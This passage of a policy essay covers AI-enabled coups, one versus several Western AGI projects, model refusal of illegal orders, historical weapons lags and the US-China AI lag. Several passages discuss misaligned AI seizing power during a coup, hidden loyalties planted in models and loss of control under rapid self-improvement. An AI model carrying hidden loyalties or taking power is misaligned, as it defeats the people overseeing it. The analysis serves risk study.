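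An automated army would make a coup more dangerous, even if the plotter worked for a company and had never held a military post. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's weapons as well as disabling them. An attacker could not take control of human soldiers by hacking.

Such a coup would also make loss of control more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI with force and secrets, and they could not ask many people to check its work without exposing themselves. That would give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

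No one has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on how power works and what AI might be able to do. It gives good reason to think that military control adds to the danger of open loyalty, but not that companies are safe, because both of the other routes can begin inside one.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want to merge all Western work on AGI into a single project, probably under the US government. The project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. Fewer attempts at AGI would mean fewer chances of producing a misaligned system, and spies would have fewer sites to attack. Combining the West's chips might also lengthen its lead over China, which would leave time for a pause when AI became most dangerous.

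Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether these gains would be large. Teams inside one project can also race each other, while separate companies have some reason to expose each other's faults and publish safety research. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project down. China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

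A merger would also concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models or the motive to reveal it. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so courts, newspapers and other companies would have weaker AI than the government. The project would work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

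Designers could try to limit the project's power. For example, it might do only the basic training and safety tests, then share its models with many companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought objects that the project could abandon such rules once it was powerful. Competing companies have a more dependable reason to share, since a company that stops selling its best model loses customers.

Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in return for even a modest reduction in racing. Forethought also assumes that governments can regulate several companies well enough to prevent the worst racing. The United States has since done little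 to support that assumption, and the accord its leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary. But the same government would have to write and enforce the limits on a single project, so its failure to regulate companies is a weak argument for a merger.

### An illegal order under each system

Suppose a president has lost an election and wants AI agents to search the private messages of the officials who certify the votes, looking for ways to threaten them.

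In a single classified project, an order to run a search might pass from the president to the director and then to a dozen operators. They could refuse, but the president could replace them, and they might face prosecution if they told a journalist. An inspector might have the right to read the records, but would need a reason to look and might also lose his job. The model could refuse if its developers had trained it to, but the project that received the order also controls the training, and nobody outside has an equally capable model to detect the search.

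Now suppose three companies build comparable models under a regulator. More people could start something illegal, because each chief executive would also control a powerful system. But the president would need help from people who do not work for him. They could refuse without disobeying a superior, and could challenge him in court, as Anthropic did. The officials under attack could use another company's model to find the intrusion and defend themselves.

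The president would need only one of the three companies to agree. If each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all three would refuse only one time in eight. He could also start with the company he thought most likely to agree, and if it did, he would not need to ask the others. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors took the business.

A company may not even find out about uses of its model that it would refuse. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov. Once a company has delivered a model to a classified network, the president's order goes to government operators, much as it would in a state project. Three companies would then offer little more protection than one project unless an independent body could inspect the records of how officials used the models, and that right of inspection may matter more than the number of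 companies.

### Obedience and refusal

According to Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the Pentagon holds that the government is responsible for obeying the law and does not need a vendor to build compliance into its code. This is reasonable for most orders. If an officer uses a model to spy on a neighbour, for example, a court can punish the officer afterwards.

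A successful coup leaves no independent court to rule on whether the plotters' orders were lawful. The plotters would claim to be acting lawfully, and a president could get his own lawyers to write an opinion that supported him. A model trained to obey lawful orders would then have to accept that opinion or make its own judgment about constitutional law.

A model that can refuse orders has a different weakness. Human soldiers decide separately, and in Berlin in 1920 some people gave in while others held out, but copies of one model tend to give the same answer to the same order. An army that relied on them might therefore obey or refuse almost as one. A plotter could also test different wordings of an order in private until he found one the model would obey.

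Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Models from different suppliers would at least be less likely to fail together. The Pentagon's demand for the same "any lawful use" clause from every supplier could make this advice less effective if suppliers respond by training their models to refuse less.

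Whoever decides what a model will refuse to do also gains power. If a model declines a president's order because of rules that only its maker knows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether those rules protect the constitution or the company. Publishing the rules would help, and the list could be short. For example, a model might refuse to help stop an elected legislature from meeting, or to help officials defy a final court order.

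### Is it undemocratic for a company to refuse?

The America First Policy Institute's objection to a company's "private veto" would apply even if Anthropic's decisions were wise, because another chief executive might use the same power to help a favoured politician.

Castro, who works for a think tank with corporate supporters, treats the original disagreement as an ordinary procurement dispute, in which the military may choose what to buy and a company may choose what to sell. On this view, a company that refuses to sell is not governing anyone, because the government can find another supplier. He is more troubled by the government's threats of compulsion.

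This answer works only while there are other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of its competitors, its refusal could determine what the country's armed forces could do. The democratic objection therefore becomes stronger as the AI industry becomes more concentrated, but that concentration would also make it easier for a company's leaders to seize power themselves.

The Pentagon is also just one part of a democratic government. Congress could decide which uses of AI to forbid, rather than leaving the final decision to Hegseth or Amodei. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, Senator Elissa Slotkin argued that the dispute might never have happened if such limits had already been law.

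### What Congress can do, and what it has done

A large state project needs money that only Congress can provide. For 2027 the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was part of a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. But the budget resolution the House adopted in July allowed for only $60 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and the Senate had not adopted a budget resolution by mid-November.

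Congress has less control over how the president organises the armed forces. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that officials plan to have a nominee for the post ready by early January.

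Confirmation also does little to protect an officer who later refuses an order. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that some lawmakers considered recent dismissals of top military leaders politically motivated. Political leaders can already remove people who might refuse, but this takes time and attracts attention. Replacing them with AI could reduce both the delay and the attention.

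The most important proposed limits are in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to stop autonomous systems and that the Pentagon record how those systems select targets. It would also forbid AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon can rewrite its current rules, in Directive 3000.09, without Congress's approval. Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and should change more often.

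Separate bills go further. Slotkin's would ban using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes one from Senator Adam Schiff that would protect staff who report misuse of AI and let them do so anonymously. The restrictions in Schiff's bill would also cover Pentagon support for other federal agencies. This matters because a leader who wanted to use military AI against citizens might do it through the police.

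By early December 2026 none of these limits had become law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by four votes, but the Senate had not taken up its own, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If the bills do not pass by 3 January 2027, they lapse, and the Democrats who won both chambers in November will have to start again. The previous year's defence act, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to form a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but the committee cannot stop an order.

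Most of the proposals would do more to prevent a machine from acting alone than to prevent a coup. Schiff's bill would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force by AI weapons. That helps if the AI makes a mistake, but not if the commander is part of the coup. A stronger rule would require a second person, whom the commander cannot appoint or dismiss, to approve any use of military AI inside the country.

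## How long have states kept a technological lead, in past weapons and in AI so far?

Governments that resist limits on their own use of AI often cite rivals as a reason. The strength of that argument depends partly on how long a lead lasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked to history for guidance and tabulated the years in which states acquired bombs, satellites and missiles. The table here covers six races between the United States and its nearest rival, using the dates of each side's first successful test or flight.

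| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Long-range missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
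| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, December 1977 | Russia, January 2010 | 32 years |

The lags range from four months to 32 years, so an average would mean little. The table also leaves out states that never caught up, which makes catching up look more certain than it was. A forum post, *Some examples of technology timelines*, counts 34 countries that tried to get a nuclear bomb, of which nine succeeded. The figure of 34 depends on how serious an attempt must be to qualify.

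### Tests, weapons and stockpiles

A first test is easy to date, but an armed force needs weapons that work in the field, and usually many of them. One state's lag behind another can be much longer or shorter at those later stages than at the first test.

The Soviet Union first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft in October 1951, six years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one. By the usual public estimates, the American stockpile passed 1,000 warheads in 1953 and the Soviet stockpile did so in 1959, also six years later. The Americans had 25,000 warheads in 1962, and the Soviets matched that number about 16 years later.

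Whether the United States or the Soviet Union was first to the hydrogen bomb depends on the milestone. The device that the United States exploded in November 1952 weighed more than 70 tons with its cooling equipment, too much for any bomber to carry. Nine months later the Soviets tested a bomb small enough for an aircraft, but it got most of its energy from fission, so the lag was nine months only if that bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb. In November 1955 the Soviets dropped a true two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage, from an aircraft. The Americans did not drop one until May 1956, although they had kept a few for emergencies since 1954.

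The Soviet Union flew the first long-range missile and the first satellite, then fell behind in both fields. Its missile, the R-7, needed hours of preparation and an enormous launch pad. The American Atlas missile went on alert in autumn 1959, shortly before the R-7 officially entered service. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had well over a hundred long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had a few dozen. The Soviet satellite, Sputnik, did little more than transmit a radio signal. An American spy satellite returned the first useful photographs in August 1960, and the Soviets took until 1962 to match it.

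The Soviet Union put missiles with multiple warheads into service around 1975, about five years after the United States. But Soviet missiles were bigger, and by 1980 the land-based ones carried more warheads than their American counterparts. In stealth aircraft, the American lead lasted about 34 years, from 1983, when the first American type entered service, to 2017, when China's J-20 became the first foreign type to do so. Using a different milestone changes the length of that lead little.

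### What made the lags long or short

Soviet spies shortened the American lead in the fission bomb, but probably by less than their fame suggests. Although the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years.

Some of the most valuable information about the bomb was public. Nobody could be sure that an atomic bomb would work until July 1945, and the attack on Hiroshima that August showed everyone that it did. Within two weeks of the attack, Stalin gave the Soviet project the highest priority. The American government also published an official history that month, the Smyth Report, which identified the methods that had succeeded in making bomb material. Information like this lets a follower spend heavily with much less fear of wasting the money, and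 avoid some of the methods that fail.

A shortage of uranium held the Soviets back for a while. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and he thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. But in 1945 they found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Yuli Khariton, their chief weapon designer, said this saved them about a year. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia then supplied much of what they needed. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one that August.

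Britain's experience shows how much industry and money mattered. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain knew at least as much about the bomb as Soviet spies could have told Moscow. But the US Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own reactors and factories with an economy exhausted by the war. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviets.

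Stealth aircraft show even more clearly that a state can have the knowledge to build a weapon but lack the means or the will. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and Lockheed engineers used it to design a plane that radar could hardly see. The Soviet Union had the theory first but put its money into air defences, and then it collapsed. The 32-year lag therefore partly reflects what the rival chose to build, which makes it a poor guide to how long a leader can stay ahead of a rival that is trying hard to catch up, as China is in AI.

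### What the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly

For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and it gained surprisingly little from them after Japan surrendered. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. In 1946 the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviets also tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

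The monopoly did have some value. It let the United States send most of its soldiers home without leaving Western Europe defenceless, and it made the 1949 American promise to defend its NATO allies more credible. It may also have made Stalin more careful over Berlin, where his forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid war, since the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people in the Second World War.

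One reason the United States gained no more is that it had few bombs. The stockpile held about nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. When the head of the Atomic Energy Commission briefed President Truman in April 1947, none was assembled and ready to use. The bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis could not carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

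Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again, and a threat works poorly if the other side doubts it. Another reason may be that American officials thought they had more time. If they expected their monopoly to last until 1953, they had little reason to demand everything in 1948.

The United States had its greatest numerical advantage in nuclear warheads after its monopoly had ended. It had roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union in 1953, and still more than ten times as many in 1960. By then the Soviets could destroy several allied cities in return, which made the advantage hard to use. So a lead in new weapons gives a state dominance only if it can build enough of them, deliver them and is willing to use them before its rival has even a small deterrent. The United States failed to do this with a four-year lead, which fits Kokotajlo's guess that a great power in the industrial era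 would have needed a lead of about thirty years.

### How far is China behind in AI?

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI down only by as much as the lead American companies held over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Researchers can better answer how large the lead is now, although their answers depend on the test.

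The gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one indicates how well Chinese developers can build AI. A different gap, between the best open-weight model and the best closed model (whose maker keeps its parameters private), indicates how soon anyone with enough chips can obtain a given capability. People often confuse the two, understandably, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

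For all the main estimates, evaluators basically test many models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and then find how long ago a leading model reached the follower's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

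p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model therefore has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI gave each subject equal weight.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how far open-weight models lag at hacking alone. AISI staff gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate, using a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking tasks.

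| Source | Models that trail | Tests | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | General | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | General | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese and open-weight) | General | May 2026 | About 8 months |
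| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (both Chinese and open-weight) | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (Chinese and open-weight) | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimated lags of seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight models cover different periods, so both can be right even though a Chinese open-weight model counts towards each figure. If the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, the best Chinese models overall were no further behind, so China's seven-month average must partly reflect longer lags in earlier years.

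The choice of test can greatly change the measured size of a lead, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. It was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. On AISI's main simulated network, it did worse than a model released seven months before it, which had not been among the best at hacking. CAISI put it eight months behind.

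The eight-month gap comes mainly from harder and less familiar tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on a scale where each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

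CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's data suggested that the gap was widening, whereas the independent firm Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to say which result such an agenda would favour, since a wide gap would make American companies look good and a narrow one would help officials seeking more money or tighter export controls. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which DeepSeek did not have to do.

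### Gaps in percentage points

The press has reported much smaller gaps. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3% on the LiveBench benchmark in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

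These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. A percentage gap compares scores at one moment, and scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for all the models. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. If the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, the Chinese model made about 14% more errors, which makes the two look less equal. A 3% gap could represent a lag of a week or a year, depending on how fast the leaders were improving on that test.

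A new release can also make headlines without closing the overall gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that it had reset the race overnight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published a week later by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing. The best American models did so with about 20.

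The two findings are compatible because Kimi K3 was excellent at one commercially useful skill and well behind at another that matters more to armed forces. It still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model can trail the leaders and be dangerous. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than most real targets.

### Why the real lag may be longer or shorter

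A benchmark lag may understate the real one if the follower has trained its models on questions like those in the test. DeepSeek's better results on benchmarks it chose itself are consistent with this, though developers everywhere tend to publish tests on which they do well. The leader may also have a stronger model that it has not released. Estimates based on public models would miss it, and would also miss a secret Chinese model.

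Timing introduces another error, because a lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a new model and grows every day until its next release. Lags in months also correspond only loosely to gaps in capability. Epoch put the average open-weight lag in early 2026 at four months, but the average gap on its index, eight points, was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

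The real lag may also be shorter than the measured one. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to get the best performance out of each. It also left price out of its comparison. An attempted attack on a simulated network using 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for each attempt with the American one, though this helps only with tasks that the weaker model can sometimes solve.

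Trends in the lag are even harder to measure than its size at one moment. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for the whole history of AI, because an old test makes all recent models look nearly equal, while a new one may be too hard to separate earlier models. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag at hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's estimate of 6–7 months in October need not mean that the gap widened again, since he used a different measure. A lag of roughly four to nine months fits most of the evidence, but nobody can confidently say whether it is growing or shrinking.

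### How followers catch up

Chinese developers learn a good deal from published research, and they contribute much of it. China ranks first in AI publications, according to Caixin Global's account of the Stanford report. Even a secret method can spread once people know it works, as the atomic bomb did. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could solve harder problems if it worked through long chains of reasoning first, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, with a paper describing its training.

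Open weights spread finished models as well as ideas. A developer that downloads one can skip pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and use its chips for the later stages. This helps American developers as well as Chinese ones. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model. Improving an existing model can be enough to keep up for a while. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks.

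Developers can also copy a closed model by distillation, which means putting large numbers of questions to a rival's model and training their own on the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. OpenAI is a competitor, but distillation is cheap and hard to detect, so some developers probably do it. It transfers only the abilities that appear in the rival model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. That would make sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, though the government testers switched these off for their tests. If so, safeguards meant to stop criminals also help to preserve a military lead.

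Theft could shorten the lag more suddenly than any other channel, because it could transfer the model itself. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit firms in China. No state is publicly known to have stolen the parameters of a leading model, although a successful thief would have every reason to hide it.

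Researchers who move between countries take skills with them that they can't learn from papers. Several prominent Chinese researchers have returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But they are exceptions, according to research that Qian cites. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones, and a shortage of chips gives their researchers less freedom to try ideas. At present, the movement of researchers probably helps the United States more than China.

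### Chips and export controls

AI needs electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States, although Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian doubts the common expectation that China's surveillance system will give it better training data, because developers in both countries learn mainly from the same, mostly Western, internet, and recent gains have come increasingly from specialised data that Chinese companies often have to buy. Qian thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits China most.

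The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has tightened the rules several times and sometimes relaxed them. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries and bought smuggled ones.

Even so, the difference in computing power is large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the amount added grows about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, China, with about a seventh of the American total, would be a little over two years behind. This rough calculation assumes that both countries' totals grow equally fast and ignores chips that Chinese companies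 rent abroad. But it suggests that China is much further behind in the quantity of AI it can run than in the quality of its best model.

The atomic bomb showed the same difference, with the first test coming after four years and an equal stockpile taking decades. A model's release is like a first test, and the number of copies a country can run is like a stockpile. Armed forces may care more about the number of copies. Thousands of copies of a slightly weaker model could search for flaws in enemy software faster than a few copies of the best one, provided the weaker model was able to find them. In the same newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

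Export controls have failed to stop China from building strong models. *GLM-5*, a post by one person on Hugging Face, attributes the GLM-5 model's results to Chinese hardware, though the claim needs independent confirmation. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg figures, thinks Chinese developers have become good at getting more out of the chips they have. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

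Nobody knows how large the lag would be without the controls, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. The controls have probably done more to limit how many models China can train and run than to delay its best one. Training one leading model takes a large but limited number of chips, and a developer can concentrate its supply on that, but it cannot use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments and equip an army at the same time.

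Groves's attempt to control the supply of uranium failed because the Soviets found ore elsewhere. Advanced chips may be easier to control, since only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never sold one to China. But Groves also expected his advantage to last much longer than it did, and China has spent heavily on making such machines itself.

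## Would the lag stay short once AI reaches human level?

China's lag of roughly four to nine months comes from research that people still mostly plan and direct. Once AI can do most of that work as well as people can, the current lag may be a poor guide to the future one. The leader's AI might improve itself faster than anyone could follow, or followers might copy it within weeks.

### How much depends on the number of contenders

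The eight hours that Turchin and Denkenberger put between the first of 1,000 teams and the second follow from simple arithmetic. The teams' random moments of success cut the year into 1,001 pieces, counting the wait before the first success and the time left over after the last. No piece has any reason to be longer than the others, so each lasts 1/1,001 of a year on average, or 8.75 hours. For *n* teams and a window of length *T*, the expected gap is

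*T* / (*n* + 1).

This is a mean, although Turchin and Denkenberger call their figure a median. The median is lower, at about six hours, because a few long gaps pull the mean up.

If five teams each succeeded at a random time within the same five years, the average gap between one success and the next would be 10 months (60 / 6). With 20 teams the gap would be just under three months, and with two teams it would be 20 months.

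The lag between states would be longer still, because some of the teams would be in the same country. Suppose three of the five teams are American and two are Chinese. On average, the first American team succeeds after 15 months (60 / 4) and the first Chinese team after 20 (60 / 3). The earlier of these two successes comes at 10 months on average (60 / 6), so the later one comes at 25 (15 + 20 − 10). The second country would therefore be 15 months behind the first on average.

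Real teams' finishing times are linked because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they probably finish closer together than the formula implies. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers within two hours of each other in 1876. They also expect that a team hearing of a rival's success may start its own system's self-improvement prematurely. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a large number of AI teams is weak evidence for a short lag unless many of them are serious contenders for AGI.

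### What a six-month lag could hide

How far behind a six-month lag leaves the follower depends on how quickly capability grows. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader has then gone through *L*/*d* doublings that the follower has not, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

With a lag of six months, the factor is 2.8 if capability doubles every four months and 64 if it doubles every month.

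What these factors mean depends on which measure of capability is doubling. One common measure is the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. When the follower's AI could complete tasks that take a person a day, the leader's could complete tasks that take nearly three days at the slower rate, or 64 working days (about three months) at the faster one. At the faster rate, the leader's AI could probably run whole projects that the follower's could only help with, though that would not make it 64 times as useful to an army.

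The factor also changes if progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the leader's next three doublings take four months, two months and one month. When the leader finishes the third, a follower six months behind is only one month into the first, and the leader is almost seven times as capable. If the leader then hits a limit, the follower catches up six months later. A large gap can therefore open and close while the lag stays the same, and it would matter mainly if the leader could use it to do something lasting before it closed.

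### Why the lead might widen

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Bostrom expects the gap between the leading project and the next one to grow, because further improvements become easier as an AI gets better at improving itself. Aschenbrenner uses a similar feedback loop to argue that a lead of a few months might be decisive.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has the most detailed estimate of how much research AI could do. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.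 Fields that need slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or software.

This growth would not by itself widen the lead. If both countries follow the same trend and one is six months behind, the follower will always have a fifth as much AI research effort as the leader, because 25-fold growth over a year is fivefold growth over six months. The lead would widen only if the leader's extra research made its progress faster than the follower's at the same stage, or if the follower lost access to the leader's ideas.

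The lag could stay short or grow. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are so close together largely because researchers who change jobs take secrets with them. A government that treated those secrets as a matter of national security could stop much of this movement. It could also make the best models harder to copy by stopping companies from selling access to them. Rivals would then learn much less through the routes that keep the lag at a few months today, just as AI began to do more of the research.

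### Why the lead might close

Turchin and Denkenberger contrast Bostrom's view with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law. Under such a law, if an AI needs ten units of effort to reach one level, it needs 100 for the next and 1,000 for the one after that. The leader soon spends most of its time on very hard improvements while the follower is still making easier ones, so the gap shrinks.

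Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough for dominance. If AI capability is imagined as a series of numbered levels, they argue, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise says that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States dominant. On this view, dominance requires a large lead, which several factors make less likely.

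Copying usually takes fewer resources than discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra chips and data bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, while a follower can also use distillation. Theft would be hard to prevent. AI companies are usually placed at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can hold off the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no quick fix would raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. States that fall behind might also sabotage the leader's work.

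But a theft closes the gap only briefly unless the thief can keep stealing or continue the research itself. If the leader's capability doubles every month and the thief cannot improve the stolen model, the leader will be eight times as capable as the thief after three months. Delaney notes that a shortage of chips might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

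Limits on computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and this would help to keep the gap small. But the same limits would also make it harder for a follower with fewer chips to catch up. If chips limit progress, the leader is therefore likely to have a steady lead rather than one that keeps growing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the objection that an intelligence explosion would overcome all these obstacles. They point out that a state must keep control of its AI to dominate others with it, and that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that full self-improvement might increase this risk. The risk is a good reason for a government not to count on winning. But it gives the rival no reason to feel safer, since the rival might face a hostile AI instead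 of a hostile state, and it does not show that the lag would stay short.

### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

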